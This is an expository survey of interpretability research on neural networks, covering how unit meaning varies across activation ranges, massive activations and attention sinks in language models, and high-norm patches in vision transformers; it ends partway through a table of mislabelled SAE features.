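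## How meaning changes along a unit's activation range

The ten inputs that activate a unit most strongly are a tiny share of all the inputs that activate it, and they may rank highest partly because they are far from the mean. They are enough to explain the unit only if inputs with ordinary activations resemble them, or if ordinary activations hardly affect what the network does. Inputs with ordinary activations resemble the top ten for some units but not for others. In image networks, ordinary activations seem to have more than a slight effect on what the network does.

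### How much of a neuron's effect comes from the top

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the highest activations matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded what this did to the network's answers on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. (They treat a whole channel as a neuron and average its activation over all positions in the image.) The impact of the neuron on an image x is

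I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2.

Here ΔAcc is the difference the neuron makes to accuracy on that image, as a share of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the same for the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. A positive impact means the neuron helps.

Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from the images that activate it most. If β is the fraction of images included, then

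TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top β of images) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The actual average was 1.5 per cent for the top 0.2 per cent of images and 31 per cent for the top 10 per cent. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the effect of each band of images:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average |
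|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.5 |

A strongly activating image contributes much more to a neuron's effect than a typical one, but there are too few such images to account for much of the total. The 15 images that MILAN describes account for about 0.26 per cent of it. The 10 per cent of images with the highest activations account for more of the effect in later layers, at 39 per cent in the last group of layers compared with 12 per cent in the first layer.

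Because the formula uses absolute values, harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. Removing pure noise from a network would also change its output slightly on every image. The measure therefore shows that the neuron's weak activations affect the output, but not that they are meaningful.

### Snow at the top, dogs lower down

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136, in the last group of layers, into eight equal bands from zero to its maximum and plotted which categories of image fell in each. Images of snow and skiing dominate the high bands, while dog-like animals are common in the lower ones. Methods that describe only the top images miss these animals.

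Neuron 140 changes less. It responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. An accurate label for the whole range would be a general one such as "birds" rather than the name of the species at the highest activations.

To describe such neurons, Oikarinen and Weng use linear explanations, which predict the activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

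s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … ,

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A program first fits weights for thousands of concepts to the neuron's activations on 70 per cent of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short explanation by adding one concept at a time. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no further concept raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02. The SigLIP version used 4.7 concepts on average for neurons in ResNet-50's last group of layers.

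Suppose the formula for a neuron like 136 were 2.0 × P(snow) + 0.8 × P(dog), with invented weights. A ski slope would score 2.0, a dog on a sofa 0.8 and a dog in the snow 2.8. If the dataset had enough sled dogs, they would fill the top ten, and a reader might call the unit a sled dog neuron. The formula predicts that the unit also responds to empty ski slopes and to dogs on sofas, which that label would not suggest. However, the activation alone doesn't show what is in the picture, because 0.8 could come from a dog or from a picture in which snow is only 40 per cent likely.

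On images not used for fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation.

### Human predictions for less extreme images

If the images that activate a unit most strongly represent the rest of its range, people who have seen them should be able to predict the unit's response to more ordinary images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with online participants. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine from the bottom of its range, and had to say which of two new photographs activated the unit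 more. Guessing would be correct half the time.

In the easy version, the two photographs also came from the extreme ends of the range. When the reference images were photographs, participants were correct about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models. For two of the models, the researchers then chose the two photographs from less extreme points, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile and the corresponding points at the lower end, but still took the reference images from the very ends. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and dropped further as the photographs became less extreme. When the reference images were generated, accuracy fell close to 50 per cent.

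Part of this drop would occur even if the unit's meaning never changed, because the two photographs' activations also get closer together. If activations were normally distributed, photographs at the 99th and 1st percentiles would be 4.7 standard deviations apart, but those at the 85th and 15th only 2.1. Comparing two photographs from the upper half of the distribution, with a fixed difference in activation between them, would separate the two effects.

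Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because the new photographs belonged to a different mode of the unit's behaviour. They rejected this explanation because each unit's activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. But a single peak can contain two groups, since two equally large normal distributions with the same standard deviation merge into one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A unit could therefore respond to snow at one activation level and dogs at another without producing a second peak.

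The units that people found easiest to interpret at extreme activations did not reliably stay easy to interpret at less extreme ones. A high score on a unit's top images is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will hold at lower activations.

### A separate explanation for each band

Another response is to divide the range into bands and explain each one. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extend the logical formulas described earlier, which usually cover only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations. Their method sorts all of the neuron's non-zero activations into groups of similar values, treats the range from lowest to highest value in each group as a band, and finds the best formula for each band. They found that the lowest and highest activations matched different categories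 of label. They also report that the network uses several ranges of activation to make decisions.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, give average scores for 512 neurons in a network trained to recognise scenes. They used five bands and allowed up to three concepts per formula. The table shows the scores with human labels:

| Band | Overlap between band and formula | Share of the band that the formula covers | Share of the formula's locations that lie in the band |
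|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.22 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 23% | 14% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.07 | 18% | 14% |

The lowest band probably has the best scores because of its size, not because weak activations are the easiest to explain. Low activations are usually much more common than high ones, and a formula such as "wall or sky or floor" can cover a large part of many photographs. Larger areas overlap more by chance. If a band and a formula each covered a random 30 per cent of all locations, their overlap would be 0.18, compared with 0.005 if each covered 1 per cent. A fair comparison of the bands would have to subtract the overlap expected by chance.

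In the highest activation band, an average of 82 per cent of locations are not covered by the best available formula. Three labelled concepts therefore describe only a small part of what activates these neurons, even at the top of their range.

Describing a neuron with three concepts in each of five bands also produces 15 concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too many for a reader to combine. They keep their own explanations shorter by assuming that each concept adds the same amount to the neuron's activation wherever it occurs. A concept that matters only within one band would not fit that assumption.

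### A band for each concept

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from the concepts instead of the bands. Their method, NeuronLens, takes all inputs labelled with a concept and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on them. It then assigns the concept the band

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ].

With τ set to 2.5, the band contains almost 99 per cent of the activations if they are normally distributed. The concept belongs to the region around its mean activation, which need not be at the top of the neuron's range.

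Haider and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, on news articles in four categories. They associate its neuron 1525 mainly with science and technology. Articles about microchips produce activations near the neuron's mean, while articles that mix technology with business, such as one about subscription plans for wireless internet, produce activations near the upper boundary. A reader who saw only the upper articles might call this a business neuron. Haider and colleagues show only three articles for each level, so the example doesn't establish how common such shifts are.

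For a larger test, they tried to make models lose the ability to recognise one category while leaving the others intact. They selected the neurons that activated most for the target category, which made up 30 per cent of the layer in Llama and 50 per cent in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. They then set those neurons to zero, either always or only when the activation was within the target category's band. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

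| Model and dataset | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, bands only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, bands only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the change to bands damaged the target category almost as much as changing whole neurons did, and it damaged the other categories less. It also did less harm to Llama's general language ability. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with bands and to about 12 with whole neurons. On news articles, however, GPT-2's confidence in the other categories fell more with bands than with whole neurons, even though its accuracy fell less.

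These results show that different categories don't occupy exactly the same values. They are weaker evidence that each category has its own region, because bands this wide overlap heavily. If two categories have normally distributed activations with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart, 93 per cent of the second category's activations lie within the first one's band. The figure is 69 per cent at two standard deviations and 31 per cent at three. The large losses in Llama's other categories are what one would expect from such overlap. Changing a band also alters fewer activations than changing the whole neuron, which by itself should do less damage. A useful control would alter the same number of activations in a randomly chosen band.

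It is also unclear whether the network uses a middle band differently from the rest of the range. If a later layer only multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight, an activation of 2 has twice the effect of an activation of 1, so no single weight can make that layer respond to values near 2 but not to those near 1 and 3. A network can pick out a middle band by combining several nonlinear units, but NeuronLens doesn't test whether it does. The bands may describe where categories fall along a neuron without being how the network tells them apart.

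### SAE features from strong to weak

SAEs are meant to give each feature one meaning, so a feature's meaning should change less along its activation range than a neuron's does. Paulo and Belrose examined this with their intruder task, taking all four activating texts in a question from the same decile of the feature's activations. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, they were right 78 per cent of the time on the highest deciles and 65 per cent overall. A language model judge was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on the highest decile than on the lowest, but its accuracy on the lowest was still well above chance.

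The most interpretable features kept an accuracy above 75 per cent in every decile, while less interpretable ones declined more steeply. If a feature has one meaning, its weak examples should share the content of its strong ones, which would explain this stability. Paulo and Belrose's grouping also contributes to it, because a feature's overall score is its average over the deciles, and a feature that did badly in the lower ones would seldom have reached the top group.

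A variation of the task compares different levels directly. All five texts activate the same feature, but one comes from a different decile, and the judge must identify it. The judge was correct 51 per cent of the time when four texts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. With four weak texts and one strong one, accuracy was only about 13 per cent, worse than guessing. These results don't fit the view that features are on or off and have one meaning, since the judge could then only guess. They also don't fit the view that features measure a degree of something. In that case, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart, and it shouldn't matter whether the odd text was strong or weak.

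One possible reason is that strong examples resemble one another while weak ones vary. A weak text then stands out among strong ones, but a strong text among weak ones may look like the most typical, so the judge picks a different text. If so, someone who reads only the top examples will get roughly the right topic but will expect the feature to be more consistent than it is.

The SAEs in this study also allowed only 32 features to be active at any token, which removed many weak activations before the test began. Even the lowest decile contains only activations that were among the 32 strongest at their token. The results therefore can't be applied directly to neurons, most of which have some activation on most inputs.

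### What the middle of a range can reveal

Ordinary activations can also reveal what top examples don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60 per cent of the training images, the shape could be identified from its position, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. Comparing the network's representations showed that it had learned to use position to some extent.

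The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares in no particular place, so they showed no effect of position. Of six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Position had presumably raised the scores of the shapes on the left and lowered those of the squares elsewhere. However, six images is a small sample. If a third of all images had their shape on the left, four or more out of six would have it there by chance about one time in ten.

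Experiments with photographs provide firmer evidence. In one dataset of celebrities, only about 1 per cent of the training images show blond men, and a network trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on feminine features. O'Mahony and colleagues selected images with scores near zero, removed those that seemed mislabelled, and sorted the rest into clusters. One cluster showed people with hair between blond and brown, another contained images with poor lighting and similar faults, and a third showed blond people with masculine features. They then retrained the network's final layer on balanced data from the clusters.

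This raised accuracy on the group the network handled worst from 48 to 86 per cent, and from 68 to 88 per cent in a similar test with birds and misleading backgrounds. Average accuracy fell from 95 to 91 per cent for the celebrities and by less than one point for the birds. An earlier method that clusters all images, not just those from the middle, reached only 54 and 76 per cent on the worst groups, and none of its celebrity clusters matched the network's bias.

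These units are the network's outputs, and a score near zero roughly marks the images whose classification is uncertain. A hidden neuron has no such point, so a researcher wouldn't know in advance which part of its range to inspect. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

### Strongly negative values

The inputs at the bottom of a range need not be the opposite of those at the top, or have any visible relation to them. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, suppose the directions stand for "is written in French", "mentions a dog" and "contains a date". A text that has only the dog property, with strength *t*, scores −*t*/2 on the French direction. A text that also contains a date, with the same strength, scores −*t*. The lowest-scoring texts on the French direction will therefore be those that mention dogs and contain dates.

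Some directions have two related ends. For example, the first principal component that Nikolaev and Padó found in BERT runs from short phrases to mostly long sentences.

Researchers can ignore the bottom of a unit's range if the network sets negative values to zero. Otherwise, a strongly negative value can affect later layers as much as a strongly positive one, so researchers also need to explain the inputs that produce it.

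The lower end also complicates the human tests, because participants in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues saw images from both ends. Someone who recognised only what the lowest-activating images had in common could still choose correctly by rejecting the photograph that resembled them. The participants' accuracy therefore measures how well people understand the two ends together.

### Activations beyond the usual range

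Researchers sometimes push a unit past any value it takes on real inputs, for instance by multiplying its activation, to see how the output changes. The polytope account of neural networks gives a reason to expect the unit's meaning to change as its activation increases. The account applies to networks whose units set negative values to zero, so that each unit is either on or off for a given input. All the inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a polytope, a region with flat sides, in which the network computes a single linear function. When an activation grows enough to cross into another polytope, the network computes a different linear function.

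For example, suppose a unit's activation *a* is normally between 0 and 4, and two later units compute max(0, *a*) and max(0, *a* − 5). The output is the first minus twice the second.

| Activation *a* | First later unit | Second later unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 | −2 |

Within the usual range, output rises with activation. Above an activation of 5, the second unit switches on and the effect reverses. The unit's ordinary top examples would not show this reversal, because none of them reaches 5.

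The effect depends on the constant in the second unit. If a network had no such constants, doubling a whole activation vector would double every later value without switching any unit on or off. Crossing a boundary may also change little, because the functions on either side may be almost the same. A direction's meaning can therefore depend on scale, but how often it does has to be found by experiment.

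This is a further reason for caution about activation maximisation. In the study by Baeumel and colleagues, the method pushed BERT's neurons far above the level that any single word produced. BERT doesn't have exact polytopes, because its activation function curves smoothly instead of switching on at a point, but the same concern applies.

### Are weak activations noise?

Researchers who rely on top examples can defend the practice by arguing that weak activations are noise, and superposition supports this view. Suppose an input has ten properties, each with strength 10, whose directions in a 768-dimensional space are unrelated to a unit's direction. Together they add a random amount to the unit's score, with a standard deviation of √10 × 10/√768, or about 1.1. Suppose also that the unit's own property occurs in one input in 1,000 and adds 10 to the score. More than 99 per cent of inputs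 that score above 5 then have the property, but only about 2 per cent of those that score above 2 do. In this case, the top examples would show what the unit represents more clearly than ordinary examples, most of which would reflect random overlap with unrelated properties.

A network combines activations from many units. Suppose a property adds only 0.5 to the activation of each of 100 units, and each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.1. No single unit reveals much about the property, but the sum of the activations contains a signal of 50 and noise of only about 11. A circuit, meaning a group of connected units that together carry out a computation, can therefore use activations that look like noise on any one unit.

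The evidence suggests that weak activations can carry meaning. The dogs that activate neuron 136 at lower levels form a recognisable group, which random interference wouldn't produce. The images of celebrities that produced mid-range activations contained enough information to correct a network's bias. Most of the weakest activations of SAE features are harder to interpret than strong ones, but people and language models still recognise a common theme in them more often than chance.

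None of this shows that most weak activations are meaningful. Top Impact can't show whether they are, because removing noise also changes a network's output. A more direct test would set a neuron's activations to zero when they are below some level and measure overall accuracy, then do the same for many neurons at once to measure their joint contribution. If weak activations are noise, accuracy should stay the same or improve as the level rises. The level at which accuracy began to fall would show how far down the range an explanation has to reach.

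## Massive activations and high-norm tokens

The very largest activations in a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and nearly all current language models) usually carry almost no meaning, even though weak activations can be meaningful. The largest values hardly change from one text to the next, so they can't indicate a topic that only some texts have.

### Large constants

Massive activations are roughly 1,000 times the median or more. Sun and colleagues give these magnitudes for one layer of three language models:

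| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 0.3 |

A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in a layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. In the larger LLaMA2-70B, some massive activations exceed 15,000 in magnitude.

Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B had a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1 per cent of its average size. A typical activation in the same model averaged −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero had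 no effect. When they instead replaced each massive activation with its average over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. Because the model depends on these values but not on their variation between texts, Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a network adds whatever the input.

A list of top-activating examples for such a dimension would be useless or misleading. If the massive value is positive, the list might contain the first tokens of ten unrelated texts, ranked by fluctuations of a few per cent. In LLaMA2-70B, some digits also have massive activations, but only in contexts such as dates and years. A reader who saw several of these could easily conclude that the dimension encodes dates.

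Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. An outlier feature is a whole dimension with large values at many tokens. Its magnitude must exceed 6 at more than 6 per cent of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers, for over 90 of 100 texts. Sun and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations. The definitions make overlap unlikely, because two or three massive tokens in a text of 4,096 tokens are far below 6 per cent. The result still shows that dimensions with massive activations are seldom large elsewhere.

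### How a network writes and removes them

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every block adds its output to the token's vector, so a large value stays until another block cancels it.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that named massive activations, traces this process in several Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes the massive values, and block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically change the affected dimensions by a hundredth to a thousandth as much.

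A single block can write such large values because this kind of feed-forward block multiplies pairs of projection scores together. In the affected dimensions, the two directions in the pairs that matter are nearly the same, so the output is close to a square:

output ≈ λ(s · h)²,

where h is the token's vector after normalisation, s is the shared direction, and λ is a large constant for that dimension. Normalisation gives every vector the same length, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A vector at a random angle to s has a projection score of about 1 in magnitude, while one that points exactly along s has a score of 64. Squaring turns this 64-fold difference into a 4,096-fold one. The affected dimensions all have nearly the same s, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

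Tokens align with s mainly because of their position. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. These transformations turn its vector towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each item in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and found that over 98 per cent developed massive activations there, in all seven models tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. The same items rarely developed massive activations later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can do so because, like the first token, they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

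Other studies of language models support this account. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* found the extreme values at the same kinds of token and traced them to unusually large weights in the second layer and the last two layers of LLaMA2-7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and that their direction then stays stable.

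### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations often become attention sinks, meaning they receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Each head in an attention block computes a query, a key and a value from every token's normalised vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values.

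Normalisation makes a token with massive activations look almost the same in every text. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of about 2,970. Normalisation reduces that length to 64 by dividing every activation by about 46. The massive activations become 55.1 and −32.5, while an ordinary activation of 0.2 becomes 0.004. These figures leave out a learned scale factor for each dimension. The differences between such tokens nearly vanish, so their keys are almost constant, and many heads learn queries that match them.

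This may be useful because a head's weights must add up to 1 even if it has nothing relevant to contribute. *Systematic Outliers* found that sink tokens have small value vectors, so putting most of the weight on them effectively turns the head off. If one of them takes 90 per cent of the weight and its value is close to zero, the head adds only about a tenth of what it would otherwise have added.

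Researchers disagree about how closely sinks depend on massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue that massive activations cause both sinks and the concentration of a text's vectors along very few directions in the middle layers. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the special token that opens each text. The token's vector then stayed no more than twice as long as the others, and the share of heads with a sink there fell from 85–100 per cent to zero. The concentration in the middle layers also disappeared.

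They also prove that one very long vector is enough to produce the concentration. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and c = M/R. The leading direction then accounts for at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

of the total, where α measures how well the other vectors align with the first, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first vector has a length of 1,000 and there are 1,000 others with a length of 1. Then c is 1,000, and the leading direction accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the total even if α is zero. The first principal component has the same weakness, so a researcher who includes the first token may find that PC1 mostly separates that token from the rest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that the middle layers compress information about the text. The concentration is weak evidence for this, since it would occur however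 varied the other tokens were.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training each time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads with an attention sink.

| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity (lower is better) |
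|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Learned gates that can turn down attention outputs | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions late in a text | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The second and third models had sinks but much smaller extreme activations. The last model had activations ten times as large as usual but far fewer sinks. This is compatible with the result for LLaMA3, whose heads presumably came to rely on massive activations during training. A model that never has massive activations can learn another way to produce sinks.

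These models had about the same perplexity with or without massive activations, so the values seem to be a by-product of a common design rather than something that language requires. However, the models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a larger run might reveal differences.

### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

Some extreme values vary with the text but still don't correspond to any topic. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They ranked all the activations by magnitude and called a dimension an outlier if its median activation was in the top 1 per cent. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these dimensions, out of several thousand.

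Pythia-12B had 36. Macocco and colleagues set them to zero, then did the reverse and set all the other dimensions to zero:

| Dimensions kept | Correct next tokens | Distinct tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.0% | 7,504 |
| All except the 36 | 34.3% | 11,116 |
| Only the 36 | 4.7% | 195 |

With only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Without them, it predicted a wider range of words and was right less often. Removing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference.

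The outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent tokens such as "the" and "a". A token's score is the dot product of the model's final hidden state and the token's vector, and the vectors of frequent tokens tend to align with these dimensions. For the words whose scores they raise most, Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the score as the other 5,084 dimensions together. If a rarer word fits better, the other dimensions can outweigh them. This mechanism may partly explain why frequent tokens were hubs in the prediction rankings of a smaller Pythia model.

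These dimensions have a clear function, but top-activating examples would be unlikely to reveal it. A list of such examples might contain passages about rivers, football and chemistry that all stop just before "the". A reader would have to look at the model's next prediction to see what the passages share.

The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions barely affected accuracy. In Stable-12B, accuracy fell from 49 to 30 per cent, but the model predicted fewer distinct words instead of more. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in BERT, which predicted frequent words more often after its extreme dimensions were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because BERT is a different type of model and the earlier study defined outliers differently.

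### High-norm patches in images

Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and treat each one as a token. In many of these models, a few patches have vectors with a much higher norm, or length, than the rest. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses patches with redundant content, such as plain background, to store information about the whole image. They also found that training the network with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, eliminates the unusually high norms in the patches.

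Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) retested these claims in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as others to be in low-information areas. Darcet and colleagues had linked high-norm patches to models with over 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in several smaller models. They did not find them in the original DINO or in DINOv2-B, the second-smallest DINOv2 model.

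In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. These neurons were highly active at every high-norm patch and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues could move the high norms to any patches they chose, including a group in the shape of a heart, by copying each neuron's highest activation to those patches and setting the neuron to zero elsewhere.

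These neurons can produce a high norm at any patch, and the network relies on them for something other than recognising background. When Jiang and colleagues set them to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent. Moving the high norm to a blank extra token left accuracy unchanged. A reader would probably call them background neurons, because their top-activating patches would mostly show sky, walls and other plain surfaces.

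Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify an ImageNet picture from a single DINOv2 token. Accuracy was 84.5 per cent with a high-norm patch token, 73.3 per cent with a token from the centre of the image, and 85.6 per cent with the classification token. What a picture shows can therefore be easier to identify from a background token than from a central one, even though the central patch is more likely to contain the object. But high-norm tokens hold less local detail. According to Darcet and colleagues, a patch's position and pixels are harder to recover from a high-norm token than from other patch tokens.

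Sun and colleagues interpret the high norms differently. They also found massive activations in vision transformers, in fixed dimensions but at varying patches. They argue that these activations and the registers act as constants that don't depend on the image. Both accounts could be right about different parts of the vector. A few massive dimensions could hold a constant while the many ordinary ones hold information about the image. A classifier trained on the whole vector could use that information. In that case, the extreme values would only indicate which token holds it.

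### What the patches encode

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether a patch's own content determines its high norm. They cut two overlapping crops from each image, offset diagonally by one patch, and ran both through CLIP, which matches images with text. The patches in the overlap were identical, but the high norms often moved to different ones. In the smallest model, attention to high-norm patches moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between crops, while attention to other patches moved by 2.5. Part of this gap is expected, because attention concentrated on a few points moves far when one of them changes. But since a patch can gain or lose its high norm while its pixels stay the same, its content alone can't determine that norm.

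Ro and colleagues also trained SAEs on these models and separated features that stay in place between crops from those that move. In the smallest model, the moving features were about 50 times as active at high-norm patches as at others. The images that most activated a moving feature often had less in common than those for a stable feature, though for some moving features they shared a theme. This fits the view that moving features represent properties of the whole image, which wouldn't be visible in the patch alone.

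Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, conclude instead that high-norm patches carry texture and structure. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of the smallest DINOv2 model and had a vision-language model describe the nine patches that activated each feature most. The descriptions for features from high-norm patches were mostly of texture and background, while those for features from registers were of objects and other high-level concepts.

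The descriptions are weak evidence for this because high-norm patches tend to lie in the background, so pictures of them will show background even if their vectors encode the whole image. Varma and colleagues also compared the features with concepts from CLIP and got similar results, but much of their analysis was qualitative. They defined high-norm patches as the 2.37 per cent with the longest vectors, which selects some patches even in a model without real outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no such outliers in DINOv2-B, the next size up.

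Setting the five most active register features to zero reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for features from high-norm patches. But zeroing the five least active register features reduced it by 47 per cent, so the drop seems to come from disturbing the registers at all, regardless of what the features represent. The classification results and the shifted crops are better evidence, and both favour the whole-image account.

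### Information in the tails of GPT-2

A forum post reports an experiment in which extreme values did carry some information about a text's content. Its author had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences on ten subjects, each with one of twelve attributes, such as being in Japanese or in all capitals. For each combination of subject and attribute, the author estimated how often activations of different sizes occurred at each layer of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, ignoring which dimension they came from. The author then assigned each new sentence to the combination under which its activations were most likely.

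The author did this once with all activations and once with only the few dozen per layer in the tails, which formed small peaks separate from the main distribution. Using only the tails failed almost completely in the two smaller Pythia models. In the other four models, it improved the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes compared with using all activations.

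The information about subjects was limited. Many subjects had scores between 0.2 and 0.35, while random guessing among ten equally common subjects would score about 0.1. The attributes that stood out were Japanese, Spanish and capital letters, which concern the form of a text more than its topic. The test sentences also came from the same language model as the sentences used to estimate the distributions, so shared phrasing may have raised the scores.

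Massive activations probably contributed little to telling subjects apart. According to Sun and colleagues, in GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, and a value that is the same for every text can't distinguish subjects. The useful values were more likely the merely large ones, which are much more numerous. Some of these may come from a few dimensions with unusually large values. If so, an activation's size would partly indicate its dimension, even though the method ignores dimensions.

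The experiment shows that dozens of large values together contain some information about a text. It doesn't test whether any one of them corresponds to a concept, or whether the inputs that most activate a given unit have anything in common. Repeating the experiment without the first token and recording each value's dimension would show whether the information lies in the sizes of the values or in which units produce them.

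## What massive activations do to sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct all the activations it receives, including massive ones. Massive activations hardly vary with the text, so the features that reconstruct them can be extremely active without corresponding to any topic. Researchers often decide which features to study by ranking them by activation or importance, and these features can reach the top of such rankings.

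### One token at the top of many lists

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE features in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had labelled the features by reading texts that activate them. Some features behaved in ways that their labels don't explain:

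| Layer | Label (shortened) | Unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Climate change and its impacts | Active on 96.7% of tokens |
| 7 | Financial and regulatory terms | Active on 96.6% of tokens |
| 30 | Accountability in institutions | Active on 93.9% of tokens |
| 1 | The word "this" | Activation of 245.0 at the begin-of-text token |
| 20 | Monetary values and financial information | Activation of 156.0 at the begin-of-text token |
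| 30 | Skincare and personal well-being | Activation of 131.0 at the begin-of-text token |
| 20 | Weight loss and body shaping | Activation of 100.5 at the begin-of-text token |

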